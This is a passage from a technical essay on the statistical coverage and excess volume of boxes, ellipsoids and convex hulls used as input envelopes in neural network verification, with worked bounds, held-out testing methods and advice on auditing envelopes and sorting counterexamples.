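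Computing the axes from one part of the data and the ranges from the rest restores the guarantee, but splitting the 1,904 sentences in half would leave 952 for the ranges and lower the guaranteed coverage to 19%. The covariance ellipsoid has the same problem, since every training point affects its shape, but splitting the data gives it a much stronger guarantee. If the centre and matrix come from separate data, only the radius remains to be fitted, and the expected miss rate is at most 1/(N + 1) in any dimension.

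### From an average to a guarantee about one box

An expected miss rate is an average over all the training sets that someone might have collected. An unlucky training set can give a box that misses more inputs than average, so a user will want a statement that holds with high confidence for their particular box.

In 1941 Samuel Wilks worked out how much of a distribution lies between the smallest and largest of N independent observations. John Tukey extended the idea to d dimensions in 1947 by cutting space into blocks. His method removes everything below the smallest value in the first coordinate and sets aside the data point that determined the cut. It then does the same above the largest value among the remaining points, moves on to the second coordinate, and continues until 2d cuts have left a box. For a continuous source, each removed block has an expected probability of 1/(N + 1),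 and the distribution of their total probability does not depend on the source. Later cuts ignore the points already set aside, so Tukey's box lies inside the min-max box, and the min-max box misses no more new inputs than Tukey's does.

With k = 2d, the result is

P(miss rate > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the chance of getting fewer than k heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

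In 2008, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved that the same formula applies to any convex optimisation problem with k adjustable numbers and one constraint for each random data point. Their theorem is part of what they call the scenario approach. Fitting a box means choosing k = 2d endpoints that minimise the total width while keeping every point inside. Fitting the least-volume ellipsoid is also a convex problem, with k = d(d + 3)/2.

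For 95% coverage, these formulas require the following numbers of training points.

| Dimensions | Box, on average | Box, with 95% confidence | Ellipsoid, on average | Ellipsoid, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 199 | 311 | 399 | 554 |
| 30 | 1,199 | about 1,460 | 9,899 | about 10,620 |
| 384 | 15,359 | about 16,260 | 1,486,079 | about 1,495,000 |

Guaranteed coverage is lower when the guarantee must hold with a stated confidence rather than on average. The drop is large in five dimensions and small in 384, where the miss rate hardly varies from one training set to the next. For the 1,904 sentences, guaranteed coverage falls from 59.7% on average to 57.8% with 95% confidence.

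Neither bound guarantees anything when k is larger than N. An ellipsoid in 384 dimensions has k = 74,304 adjustable numbers, so fitting one to N = 1,904 sentences gives no guarantee about its coverage. It may still contain many new sentences, but only testing it on new sentences could show that.

Boxes fitted to image training sets are expected to contain most new images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so the bound on the expected miss rate is 1,568/60,001, or 2.6%. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, the bound is 12.3%. This coverage is unremarkable because a box around tens of thousands of varied photographs takes in most of the pixel range.

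### The smallest set with a chosen coverage

The shapes so far contain every training point, but someone who trims outliers wants the smallest shape that contains, say, 99% of them. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) study this problem for ellipsoids in *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery*. They note that any ellipsoid containing a share 1 − α of n independent sample points in d dimensions has true coverage of at least 1 − α minus an error of order √(d²/n). This bound holds however the ellipsoid was chosen, so it also applies to trimmed and covariance ellipsoids. The guarantee is weak in high dimensions. For 1,904 points in 384 dimensions, √(d²/n) is almost 9.

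Finding the smallest such ellipsoid is the harder part. Standard methods do this in polynomial time when the ellipsoid must contain every point, but the problem is NP-hard when it only has to contain a given share of them, meaning that no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. Even a rough approximation is NP-hard, because any such approximation would also determine whether a flat ellipsoid, which has zero volume, contains the required share of the points.

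Gao and colleagues therefore compare their result only with ellipsoids whose longest axis is at most β times the shortest. Suppose such an ellipsoid contains all but a share α of the points. For any γ between 0 and 1, their algorithm finds an ellipsoid that leaves out at most cα/γ of the points, where c is a fixed constant. Its axes are longer, on geometric average, by a factor of at most

(4β)^(2γ(1 + 1/d)).

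With β = 100, γ = 0.1 and 30 dimensions, the factor is about 3.4, whereas using a ball could give a factor of 100. But the algorithm may leave out 10c times as many points as the ellipsoid it is compared with. The paper also shows that efficient algorithms cannot avoid some dependence on β if the small-set expansion conjecture, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, is true.

Finding the smallest ball or cube that contains a given share of the data is also computationally hard. In *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*, Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) give an efficient algorithm that finds a set competitive in volume with the smallest such ball, but the set may be an ellipsoid. They prove that no efficient algorithm restricted to balls can do as well in every case unless P = NP. For cubes, one can centre one on each data point in turn, grow it until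 it contains the required share, and keep the smallest. Its side is at most twice the shortest possible, and the paper cites a proof that guaranteeing a factor noticeably below two is NP-hard.

These results limit how small an efficient method can make the set, but not how accurately a user can measure its coverage. The user can fit a trimmed ellipsoid with any heuristic and then check its coverage on fresh data. The second paper builds such a safeguard into its algorithm through conformal prediction, which sets a threshold by ranking exchangeable examples. The coverage guarantee then requires only exchangeability, while the size guarantee also requires a number of independent samples that grows with d².

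### Hulls and Efron's identity

No fixed number of points holds a convex hull in place, because every data point can be a corner. The counting argument still works, and for hulls it gives an exact answer. Draw N + 1 exchangeable points and call one of them new. Leaving aside exact duplicates, the new point is outside the hull of the others precisely when it is a corner, or vertex, of the hull of all N + 1. Every point has the same chance of playing the new one, so

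expected miss rate of the hull of N points = expected number of vertices among N + 1 points, divided by N + 1.

In 1965, Bradley Efron used the expected area or volume of a random convex hull to obtain its expected number of vertices, as *On the Expected Complexity of Random Convex Hulls* (2011) explains. For points spread uniformly over a region, the hull's coverage is the share of the region's volume that it contains.

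The identity gives an estimate from the training data alone. Four of the six example points are vertices of their hull, which suggests that a hull of five such points excludes about two thirds of new ones. In high dimensions, one can test whether each training point is a vertex by solving one linear program per point. If nearly all of them are, the hull will exclude nearly all new inputs. The estimate is correct on average but has no confidence level, because the same points determine both the hull and the count.

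For Gaussian data, Kabluchko and Zaporozhets (2017), in *Absorption Probabilities for Gaussian Polytopes, and Regular Spherical Simplices*, found an exact formula. Let n training points and the new point be independent, with independent standard normal coordinates. The probability that the new point is outside the hull is

2(b_{d−1} + b_{d−3} + b_{d−5} + …), with b_k = C(n, k) · g_k(−1/(k + 1)) · g_{n−k}(1/(k + 1)).

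Here g_k(r) is the probability that k jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero are all negative, when each has variance 1 + r and each pair has covariance r. In the plane, only the term n · g_{n−1}(1/2) remains. With three points the miss rate is 0.912, so a random triangle contains a fourth point 8.8% of the time. With 1,000 points the miss rate is about 1.15%, compared with at most 0.4% for the box.

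In high dimensions, hulls contain new points much less often, although they still easily enclose the centre of the data. By Wendel's classical formula, which the paper recovers as a special case, a hull of 2d such points (60 in 30 dimensions) has a 50% chance of containing the centre. But a new point is almost never near the centre. Its squared distance from the centre is the sum of d squared coordinates that average 1 each, so its distance is typically about √d.

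The hull contains such a point only if at least one training point extends at least √d in the same direction. A training point's extent in a fixed direction is a standard normal variable, and the probability that it exceeds √d shrinks roughly like e^(−d/2). On average, one training point lies that far out in a set of about 1,300 points in 10 dimensions, 258,000 in 20 or 46 million in 30. One such training point is not enough, because others must surround the new point on the remaining sides.

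### Thresholds for balls and cubes

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about N points spread uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. As the 2021 paper states it, the probability that the hull contains a new point approaches 1 as d grows if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and approaches 0 if N is below it. The 1988 original, *On the Shape of the Convex Hull of Random Points*, is about a different event, that all N points are vertices of the hull. Bárány and Füredi proved that this is nearly certain when N is 2^(d/2) divided by any small fixed power of d, and almost never happens once N is 2^(d/2) times d raised to a power slightly above 3/4.

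A training point can fall inside the hull of the others long before the hull contains a noticeable share of new points. *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) uses the Bárány–Füredi approach to show that N random points in a full ball are all vertices of their hull with probability above 1 − α whenever N is below √α · 2^(d/2). This follows because the hull of N points in a ball fills at most N/2^d of the ball. When N reaches 2^(d/2), up to about one of the N points on average can be inside the hull of the others. The share of new points inside the hull is then at most 2^(−d/2), which is still practically zero when d is large.

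Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, give the threshold for coverage itself. To contain a share e^(−x) of new points from a high-dimensional ball, the hull needs about

N = (d/2x)^(d/2)

training points. In 30 dimensions, covering half of the new points would take around 10²⁰. The version that Balestriero and colleagues quote would put the threshold at about 1,100, where the hull in fact contains at most one new point in a million. Correcting the theorem strengthens their case that hulls miss new data in high dimensions.

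The convex hull of random points needs fewer points to fill most of a cube than most of a ball. In *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid showed that, when d is very large, the hull of N randomly chosen corners of a d-dimensional cube goes from filling almost none of the cube's volume, on average, to filling almost all of it as N passes about 1.213^d. For points spread uniformly inside the cube, the threshold is about 2.14^d. In 30 dimensions these formulas give about 330 corners and eight billion interior points, but both results describe the limit as d grows, and a hull in 30 dimensions can need many more. *Threshold for the expected measure of the convex hull of random points* (2023) describes similar exponential thresholds for a large class of bounded distributions with independent coordinates.

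The result for corners also shows that volume is a poor guide to coverage. Suppose the inputs consist of independent yes-or-no features, with both answers equally likely, so every input is a corner of the cube. With very many features, the hull of a tiny share of the corners can fill most of the cube. But a corner is never an average of other corners, so a new input is inside the hull only if the training set already contains it. With 30 features and 5,000 training points, the probability is at most 5,000/2³⁰, or about one in 200,000. The min-max box, however, contains every possible input once each feature has taken both values in the training set.

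### Real images and the hull

Balestriero and colleagues also measured how often real test data fall inside the hull of the training data. They reduced the images to 10, 20 or 30 numbers by random linear projection, built the hull of the reduced training images and tested whether each reduced test image was inside it.

| Data | Training images | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
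| MNIST | 50,000 | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 81% | 48% | 22% |

If a test image is a weighted average of training images, its projection is the same weighted average of their projections, so a point inside the hull stays inside after projection. The 0% for MNIST in 30 dimensions therefore means that none, or almost none, of those test images are inside the hull at full resolution. In the same 30 dimensions, the expected miss rate of a min-max box around 50,000 points is at most 0.12%.

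The authors also reduced each image to at most 147 numbers, either by cropping it to a central patch or by smoothing and shrinking it. With both methods, the share of test images inside the hull fell towards zero on all three datasets as this number grew. The share fell more slowly for photographs than for digits. They attribute this to the photographs lying closer to a low-dimensional flat space, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar.

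New images can fall outside the convex hull of the training data even if images have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels. A camera circling an object, for example, produces a one-parameter family of pictures, which is a curve in pixel space. The hull consists of weighted averages of the training points, and a curve can bend away from those averages. If the data lie on a circle, every training point is a vertex of the hull, so a new point is always outside unless it repeats an old one. On a straight segment, a new point is inside with probability (N − 1)/(N + 1) for N training points, even if the segment sits in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so 19 points are enough for 90%.

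The number of training points needed for the hull to contain a fixed share of new inputs therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with simulations of 500,000 trials. When the data lay on a one-dimensional curve that wound through all d dimensions, the required number grew exponentially with d, as it did for Gaussian data that filled the space. When Gaussian data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions to the surrounding space did not change the required number.

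Flat dimension is a good first number to check, but it does not determine how many new inputs the hull contains. A circle and a filled disc both span a plane, yet as samples are added, the hull eventually covers the disc but never the circle. The "always" in the paper's title is also too strong for smaller tables of data. In *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) randomly split credit records from the company FICO into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and 46% of the test records were inside the hull of the training records.

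### How far outside the images are

*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the hull of the training images. It also measured how far outside they were, using the distance that Courrieu called exteriority. This distance matters because adding a small margin to the hull would include images just outside it. *First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem* (2021) repeated the membership test on MNIST and also found all 10,000 test images outside the hull.

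The diameter of the CIFAR-10 hull is 13,621, in units where each colour value runs from 0 to 255. Yousefzadeh and Mollick report that the distance from a test image to the hull ranges from 1% to 27% of this diameter and averages 10%. Two training images are on average 4,838 apart, or about 36% of the diameter, so test images are much closer to the hull than to a typical training image. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values at random, the distances to the hull became orders of magnitude larger, so the hull captures some structure that the images share.

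The distances are still large for a verifier. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a margin of δ in every value extends the hull by a distance of at most δ√3,072, or about 55δ. Reaching a test image whose distance from the hull is 1% of the diameter therefore takes a margin of at least 2.5 brightness steps, and at 10% it takes at least 25. The benchmark on small colour photographs in the 2025 verification competition allowed a change of one step around a single image.

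The closest point in the hull is a poor substitute for a test image. Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with its closest point in the hull, and a trained network's accuracy dropped from above 90% to 33%. Many of the replacements were too blurred for a person to recognise. We would learn little about the original photographs from a proof about these replacements.

For data that lie closer to the hull, held-out points can determine the margin. For example, one can compute the exteriority of each of 199 held-out points and use the 190th smallest value as the margin. If a new point is exchangeable with them, its exteriority is equally likely to take any rank among the 200, so the enlarged hull contains it with probability at least 190/200, or 95%. This is the simplest form of conformal prediction, and it works for any shape that can be enlarged by a single number. On CIFAR-10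 it would produce a valid margin, but one so wide that the proof would be unlikely to succeed.

### Counting held-out points inside a fixed envelope

For most users, a direct test is better than any of these formulas. It works for every shape in every dimension, including trimmed, rotated and shrunken ones:

1. Fix the envelope completely, including its axes, margin and trimming.
2. Draw m new inputs independently from the operating distribution, and count the number s that fall inside.
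3. Find the coverage c at which a count of s or more would have a probability of exactly 5%. This c is the lower bound, with 95% confidence.

The number of new inputs inside the envelope follows a binomial distribution, because each input is either inside or outside and the envelope no longer changes. The Clopper-Pearson bound on the probability that a new input falls inside is exact in the sense that it does not rely on a normal approximation. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published it in 1934, and common statistics packages include it.

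The percentages that Casadio and colleagues report for test sentences of this kind all match whole numbers out of 408, which would put 303 of them inside the box around the 1,904 sentences. If the box's true coverage were 72%, a count of 303 or more would occur about 17% of the time, so 72% is still plausible. At 70%, it would occur only about 3% of the time. The probability is 5% when coverage is about 70.5%, which is therefore the lower bound at 95% confidence. The formula based on the number of sides gave a lower bound of only 57.8% at the same confidence.

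The number of held-out points needed does not depend on the dimension. If 59 points all fall inside the envelope, its coverage is at least 95% with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. Showing 99% coverage at the same confidence takes 299 points, all inside, and 99.9% takes 2,995. The same calculation can show that an envelope is useless. None of MNIST's 10,000 test images fall inside the hull, so the hull's coverage is below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

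The bound is valid only if the held-out points had no influence on the envelope. The most obvious mistake is to widen the envelope until it includes the held-out points that fell outside, then report the higher count, which is partly an effect of the fitting. A less visible leak can occur when someone computes the rotation, or the scaling of each coordinate, from the full dataset before splitting it. If the envelope lies in an embedding, training the network on the held-out points may already have placed their embeddings close to those of the training data. The network's training does not affect coverage for an envelope on raw inputs, because checking whether a point is inside does not involve the network.

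Choosing the best of several envelopes by their held-out counts is also a form of fitting. Dividing the permitted error probability by the number of candidates corrects for this. If the tester had tried six boxes on the same 408 sentences and kept the one with 303 inside, each bound would need an error probability of 0.05/6, and the lower bound would fall from 70.5% to 68.7%. This reduction is small, but the tester can calculate it only with a count of the envelopes tried. Collecting more test points until the result looks good causes a similar problem, so the tester should choose m in advance.

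Near-copies can make the test look stronger than it is, because many frames from one drive, or many rewordings of one sentence, are not independent inputs. If copies of the same original end up in both the training data and the held-out data, the count of held-out inputs inside the envelope will also be too high. Splitting the data by drive, patient or original sentence avoids this overlap, but the number of independent tests is then closer to the number of drives, patients or original sentences.

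If the user enlarges the envelope after the test, the old lower bound remains valid because every input that was inside still is. The bound no longer applies if the user shrinks the envelope, for example by cutting off a corner where the verifier found a counterexample, because the smaller envelope may miss more inputs. If the held-out points guided the cut, a new count requires fresh data.

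## Measuring how much of the envelope real inputs never occupy

An envelope can contain most new inputs even when nearly all of it is empty. The min-max box around MNIST's 60,000 training images should contain over 97% of new digits on average, yet a point drawn at random from that box looks like noise. The empty part can't make a proof unsound, but the verifier may find counterexamples there, and someone then has to decide whether they matter.

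### Averages of real inputs

A convex set contains the midpoint of any two of its points, so every convex envelope around a set of photographs contains the average of any two of them. Averaging a photograph of a horse with one of a lorry gives a double exposure in which both objects are faint. Averaging two handwritten 1s that lean in opposite directions gives a grey X. Other points of the hull blend many more images. Yousefzadeh describes a CIFAR-10 test image whose closest point in the hull is a blend of 26 training images. Blending 26 unrelated images with equal weights would reduce the contrast to about a fifth of its normal level.

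Some averages of real images are realistic. If a fixed camera photographs a still scene once under a left-hand lamp and once under a right-hand lamp, the average of the raw sensor readings is the picture it would take with both lamps at half power, because light adds up. Averages are unrealistic when objects move, change shape or are replaced by other objects between photographs.

A point with d independent standard normal coordinates is typically about √d from the centre, as the previous section explained. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, shows that two such points are about √(2d) apart and that the spread of their distances from the centre does not grow with d. In simulations with 10 to a million dimensions, the variance of the distance from the centre stayed around 0.5, a standard deviation of about 0.7.

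With 384 coordinates, as in the sentence embeddings discussed earlier, typical points are therefore about 19.6 from the centre. The midpoint of two of them has half the variance in every coordinate, so it is about √192, or 13.9, from the centre. That is roughly eight standard deviations closer than a typical point. By a standard bound on sums of squared normal variables, the source produces a point that close to the centre less than once in 10¹⁶ draws. The equally weighted average of k points is about 19.6/√k from the centre.

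The midpoint of two training points is about 13.9 from each of them, while two data points are typically 27.7 apart. A monitor that accepts inputs based on their distance to the nearest training point would therefore accept these midpoints more readily than new data.

### Embeddings of length one

Many sentence encoders scale every embedding to length 1, which puts all of them on a sphere. For any weighted average of points on this sphere,

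‖λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N‖² = 1 − Σ λᵢλⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over all pairs i < j.

The sum is positive whenever two different points have positive weight, so the average is strictly inside the sphere. The convex hull therefore contains no valid embedding except the training points. This result is exact for any number of training sentences and in any dimension above one.

The argument applies only if the encoder gives every embedding the same length. In their 2022 study of questions such as "are you a robot?", Casadio and colleagues mostly used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and also tried all-mpnet-base-v2 and multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1. The first two belong to the "all" family, whose embeddings have length 1 according to the Keras model card *multi_qa_minilm_l6_dot_v1_en*. Sentence Transformers' *MSMARCO Models* lists the third among models that produce embeddings of different lengths, so the argument doesn't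 cover it.

Whether embeddings are normalised depends on the software as well as the model. According to the same Keras card, its library normalises embeddings by default, but users can turn this off. Computing the lengths of a few hundred embeddings shows whether a particular system normalises them. Later processing can also change the lengths. Rotating the axes preserves them, but Casadio and colleagues reduced some embeddings from 384 numbers to 30, which shortens them by different amounts. The reduced points no longer lie on a sphere, so their hull can contain the embeddings of new sentences.

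A point strictly inside the unit sphere can still be very close to it. The midpoint of two embeddings at distance ℓ has length √(1 − ℓ²/4). If the embeddings of two rewordings are 0.05 apart, their midpoint is only 0.0003 inside the sphere, and a network would probably treat it like either sentence. If the embeddings of two unrelated sentences are at right angles, their midpoint is 0.29 inside. The hull therefore contains points far from any valid embedding when it covers a large and varied class of sentences, but not when it covers a few close variants.

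A box around the same embeddings contains parts of the sphere, so it can contain most new sentences even though the hull contains none. Adding the condition ‖x‖ = 1 would remove the rest of the box, but the sphere is not convex, so tools that accept only linear constraints cannot use this condition.

Even in the sphere, most vectors correspond to no valid input. Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between regions of vectors and the sentences they are supposed to represent the "embedding gap", and note that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region map back to valid sentences. By volume, the fraction is exactly zero for any region, because all sentences can be listed one after another and a list of points has no volume. The same is true of digital photographs, whose pixels take only 256 values. A useful measure of excess therefore needs a tolerance, such as counting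 a vector as occupied if it lies within a stated distance of a valid input.

### The volume of boxes and hulls

Suppose that the data fill a ball of radius 1, so that the smallest box around them runs from −1 to 1 in every coordinate. Lecture notes by Fularczyk derive the volume of the ball, and dividing by the volume of the box, 2ᵈ, gives the share of the box that the data occupy:

π^(d/2) / (2ᵈ Γ(d/2 + 1)),

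where Γ(n + 1) is n! for whole numbers n. The share is 79% in two dimensions and 0.25% in ten. In 30 dimensions it is about 2 in 10¹⁴.

Most points of the box are also far from the data. Each coordinate of a random point has an average square of 1/3, so the point's distance from the centre is about √(d/3). In 30 dimensions that is 3.2, so the point is about 2.2 outside the ball, which is more than the ball's diameter. A random point is close to at least one face, but it is about as far from the nearest corner as from the centre. MMiDS Textbook's *Some observations about high-dimensional data* is therefore not quite right to describe such points as likely to be in the corners, nor is Wegner to place most of the volume near the middle of the faces.

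When a min-max box is fitted to 1,904 Gaussian points in 384 dimensions, each face is about 3.4 from the centre. A random point in the box is about 39 from the centre, twice as far as the data. Most of the box's unoccupied volume is therefore outside the shell where the data lie, while the midpoints that fill the hull are closer to the centre than the shell is.

Elekes (1986) proved the bound used in the previous section, that the hull of N points in a d-dimensional ball fills at most N/2ᵈ of the ball, in *A geometric inequality and the complexity of computing volume*. To see why it holds, suppose the origin is at the centre of the ball, and each data point xᵢ has a smaller ball whose diameter is the segment from the origin to xᵢ. A point y is outside this smaller ball exactly when y·xᵢ < y·y. If y were outside all N smaller balls, every weighted average z of the data points would satisfy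 y·z < y·y, so y could not be such an average. The smaller balls therefore cover the hull. Each has at most half the radius of the large ball and so at most 1/2ᵈ of its volume.

For 50,000 points in 30 dimensions, the hull fills at most 0.005% of the ball. In *Computing the Volume is Difficult*, Bárány and Füredi proved a tighter limit when the number of dimensions, d, is large. For dᵃ points, with a fixed, the hull fills less than (2ae log d / d)^(d/2) of the ball, where e is about 2.718. This limit shrinks faster than exponentially as d grows.

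Stretching a ball into an ellipsoid changes all volumes by the same factor, so Elekes's bound also applies to every ellipsoid that encloses the data. When d is large, almost all of such an ellipsoid lies outside the hull. The volume outside the hull doesn't measure excess, though, because new inputs also fall outside the hull, and many of them may be in the ellipsoid. The bound explains why hulls have low coverage, but not whether the points inside them are realistic.

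Volume also exaggerates small errors, as it did the effect of margins. If the data fill a 384-dimensional cube exactly and the box around it is 1% too wide in every coordinate, about 98% of the box's volume is excess. But the range of a linear function over the box grows by only 1%, so the excess makes little practical difference to the verifier.

Raw volumes are also hard to interpret, because a high-dimensional box can have a tiny volume even when its sides are fairly long. Casadio and colleagues report a volume of 6.62 × 10⁻³²⁰ for their boxes. In 384 dimensions, that corresponds to an average side of about 0.15, roughly three times the typical size of a coordinate in an embedding of length 1.

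### When a convex envelope has no excess

Some convex envelopes contain no impossible points, even in high dimensions. If a source samples uniformly from a convex set, such as a solid ball or cube, every weighted average of its points is also in that set, so the hull of the data stays within the support, the region where the source can produce points. If the set is a cube aligned with the axes, the min-max box stays inside it too. A driving simulator that picks speed, distance and road angle independently and uniformly from fixed ranges is a source of this kind.

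However, the support can be hard to determine from data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) points out that nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so a uniform distribution on a sphere approximates one on a ball. In 384 dimensions, 98% of a ball's volume is within 1% of the surface. Small measurement errors could therefore hide whether the data came from the ball or the sphere. Yet the hull lies entirely inside the support if the source is the ball, and almost entirely outside it if the source is the sphere.

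"Off-distribution" can also mean low density, but this criterion can classify a point the opposite way from typicality. Gaussian density is highest at the centre, yet typical points are far from it. The MMiDS Textbook explains that there are many more ways to be far from the centre than close to it, which makes up for the lower density further out. In 384 dimensions, the density at a typical midpoint between two data points is about 5 × 10⁴¹ times the density at a typical data point. A filter that rejects low-density points would therefore keep every midpoint, although the source practically never produces one.

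The table compares these meanings for uniform and Gaussian data in 384 dimensions, with a training set of a few thousand points. Typicality here refers only to a point's distance from the centre.

| Data source | Point in the envelope | Outside the support? | Lower density than the data? | Atypical distance from the centre? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Midpoint of two data points | yes | yes, zero | yes, too close |
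| Solid ball | Midpoint of two data points | no | no, equal | yes, too close |
| Solid ball | Random point of the min-max box | yes | yes, zero | yes, too far |
| Gaussian | Midpoint of two data points | no | no, higher | yes, too close |
| Gaussian | Random point of the min-max box | no | yes | yes, too far |
| Cube | Random point of the min-max box | no | no, equal | no |

The argument about unit-length embeddings gives the strongest of these conclusions, that hull points are outside the support. The argument about Gaussian midpoints shows only that the midpoints are atypical. For a ball in a box, the volume calculation shows that most of the box is outside the support, provided the data have a sharp boundary.

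Density depends on the scale used, so replacing a sensor reading with its logarithm changes which readings have the highest density. Typicality depends on the quantity measured, and distance from the centre is a limited measure. Multiplying the midpoint of two Gaussian samples by √2 restores its usual length and produces an ordinary Gaussian point, but an average of two photographs is still a double exposure after its contrast is restored. The case against averaged photographs therefore rests on what cameras photograph, and the Gaussian calculation is only an analogy.

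A network does not necessarily fail at an atypical point. A classifier with a flat boundary between two classes gives the midpoint of two examples of one class the same label as the examples, however unrealistic the midpoint is. Excess space in the envelope makes failures more likely because training did not penalize errors there.

### Auditing an envelope by sampling it

Real data rarely match any of these sources, so the practical way to measure excess is to draw points from the envelope and compare them with real inputs:

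1. Sample the envelope and record the sampling method.
2. Look at the samples, or decode them into something a person can judge.
3. Train a classifier to tell the samples from real inputs.
4. Count how many real inputs of the wrong class are inside.

Sampling a box takes one uniform random number per coordinate, followed by a rotation if the box is rotated. For an ellipsoid written as x = m + Ly, we draw y uniformly from the d-dimensional unit ball by choosing a random direction and a length u^(1/d), with u uniform between 0 and 1.

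Hulls are harder to sample. If we average thousands of training points using random weights that sum to one, each point gets so little weight that nearly every sample is close to the overall mean. For 1,904 Gaussian points in 384 dimensions, such samples are about 0.6 from the centre, compared with 13.9 for midpoints between pairs of points. With photographs, an auditor would see nearly the same grey blur in each sample.

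Hit-and-run samples the hull by volume. From a point in the hull, it picks a random direction, uses linear programming to find where the line leaves the hull on each side, moves to a random point on that segment and repeats. This can take many steps in high dimensions. Midpoints of random pairs of training inputs take much less computation and are probably more informative for an audit, because they show what the hull contains when only two inputs are blended, the fewest possible.

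People can check sampled images by looking at them. Sampled embeddings are harder to check because, as Casadio and colleagues explain, nobody can invert the encoder, so it is difficult to tell what sort of sentences a region contains. In 2022, they had already listed as an open question whether one can check an arbitrary region for meaningful sentences.

One partial solution is to train a decoder that turns vectors into text. A good decoder writes fluent text for almost any vector, so fluency alone is not evidence that the vector is realistic. The auditor should therefore re-encode the decoded sentence and measure its distance from the original sample. If the distance is large, that sentence does not account for the sample. If it is small, the auditor has found a valid sentence near the sample and can check whether it belongs to the intended class.

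Suppose the classifier labels 99% of held-out real inputs as real, but only 0.1% of fresh samples drawn uniformly from the envelope. Then the region it labels as real contains 99% of real inputs and takes up 0.1% of the envelope, while the rest of the envelope contains at most 1% of real inputs. The binomial calculation from the previous section gives confidence limits for the 99% and the 0.1%. For example, if the classifier labels none of 2,995 independent uniform samples as real, that region takes up at most 0.1% of the envelope with 95% confidence.

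A classifier that can't distinguish midpoints from real data may be too weak. Midpoints of Gaussian data have the same mean as the data, so the best linear classifier reaches only about 54% accuracy, while a rule based on distance from the centre is almost perfect in 384 dimensions. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of classifier, including at least one that uses squared coordinates or distances. High accuracy could also come from a trivial difference. Stored photographs have whole-number pixel values and midpoints often don't, so the auditor should round the midpoints first.

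Casadio and colleagues added 100,000 random points per class to the training data, labelling points inside their boxes as positive and points outside them as negative. Accuracy on real sentences fell by only about one percentage point, which they took as further proof that the boxes correctly enclose the classes. Another plausible explanation is that the random points are far from real sentences, so a flexible network can learn any labels for them with little effect on how it classifies the sentences. Testing whether a classifier can separate the random points from the sentences would help decide between these explanations.

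Apart from excess, an envelope may also contain real inputs of the wrong class, like the unwanted sentences that had to be cut out of boxes earlier. The property is then wrong, because proving it would guarantee that the network mislabels those inputs.

Casadio and colleagues used a language model to reword sentences. Given "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", the model produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If the verified region contained both sentences, the proof would guarantee the wrong answer to the second. People have to label the reworded sentences for the count, because labels copied from the originals would hide this error.

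The size of the excess, however accurately measured, does not predict whether a proof will succeed. Random sampling finds what is common in the envelope, but a verifier searches for the worst point, which may lie in a region too small for any sample to hit. A proof can therefore fail on an envelope with 1% excess yet succeed on one with 99.9% excess if the network satisfies the required property there.

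### Sorting counterexamples

A counterexample from a verifier is a point in the envelope where the property fails. One should run it through the deployed network before interpreting it, because rounding can make a failure appear or disappear. One can then classify it as a real fault, an implausible point, or undecided.

A counterexample reveals a real fault if the network also fails on an input that the system could receive, even if the counterexample itself is unrealistic. The counterexample may be such an input, but more often someone has to look for one nearby. For images, that could mean staging a similar scene in front of the camera. For sentences, it could mean generating many rewordings, embedding them and testing the ones closest to the counterexample.

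The size of the violation can show how far to search. Suppose the output exceeds its limit by 0.2 at the counterexample and never changes by more than 2 per unit of distance. Every point less than 0.1 from the counterexample then also violates the limit, so any real input there causes a fault, even if nobody has collected it yet.

A counterexample is implausible if it fails a test that real inputs pass. For example, an embedding of length 0.8 is clearly implausible if the encoder always produces length 1, because it is outside the support. Most cases depend on judgement or typicality. Reviewers can judge the counterexample in a shuffled set that includes real images, without knowing which is which. A team should choose the test before seeing the counterexample, because a team that wants its proof to succeed can find something odd about an inconvenient image.

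Even a carefully chosen test can dismiss real faults. A test that rejects 1% of held-out inputs may reject far more than 1% of the inputs on which the network fails, because networks tend to fail on unusual inputs. A test used to dismiss counterexamples should therefore reject only points that are very far from every held-out input.

All other counterexamples are undecided. Cheng and colleagues faced a similar uncertainty when they verified part of Audi's driving network on an envelope around its internal values. They could prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, but not that it never suggests steering straight ahead. They suspected that the network was the main reason, but they also found that min-max boxes around the internal values were often much too large, and sometimes added bounds on the differences between neighbouring values. Without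 an image that makes the network suggest steering straight on such a bend, an outsider cannot tell how much of the failure to prove the second property is due to the network and how much to the envelope.

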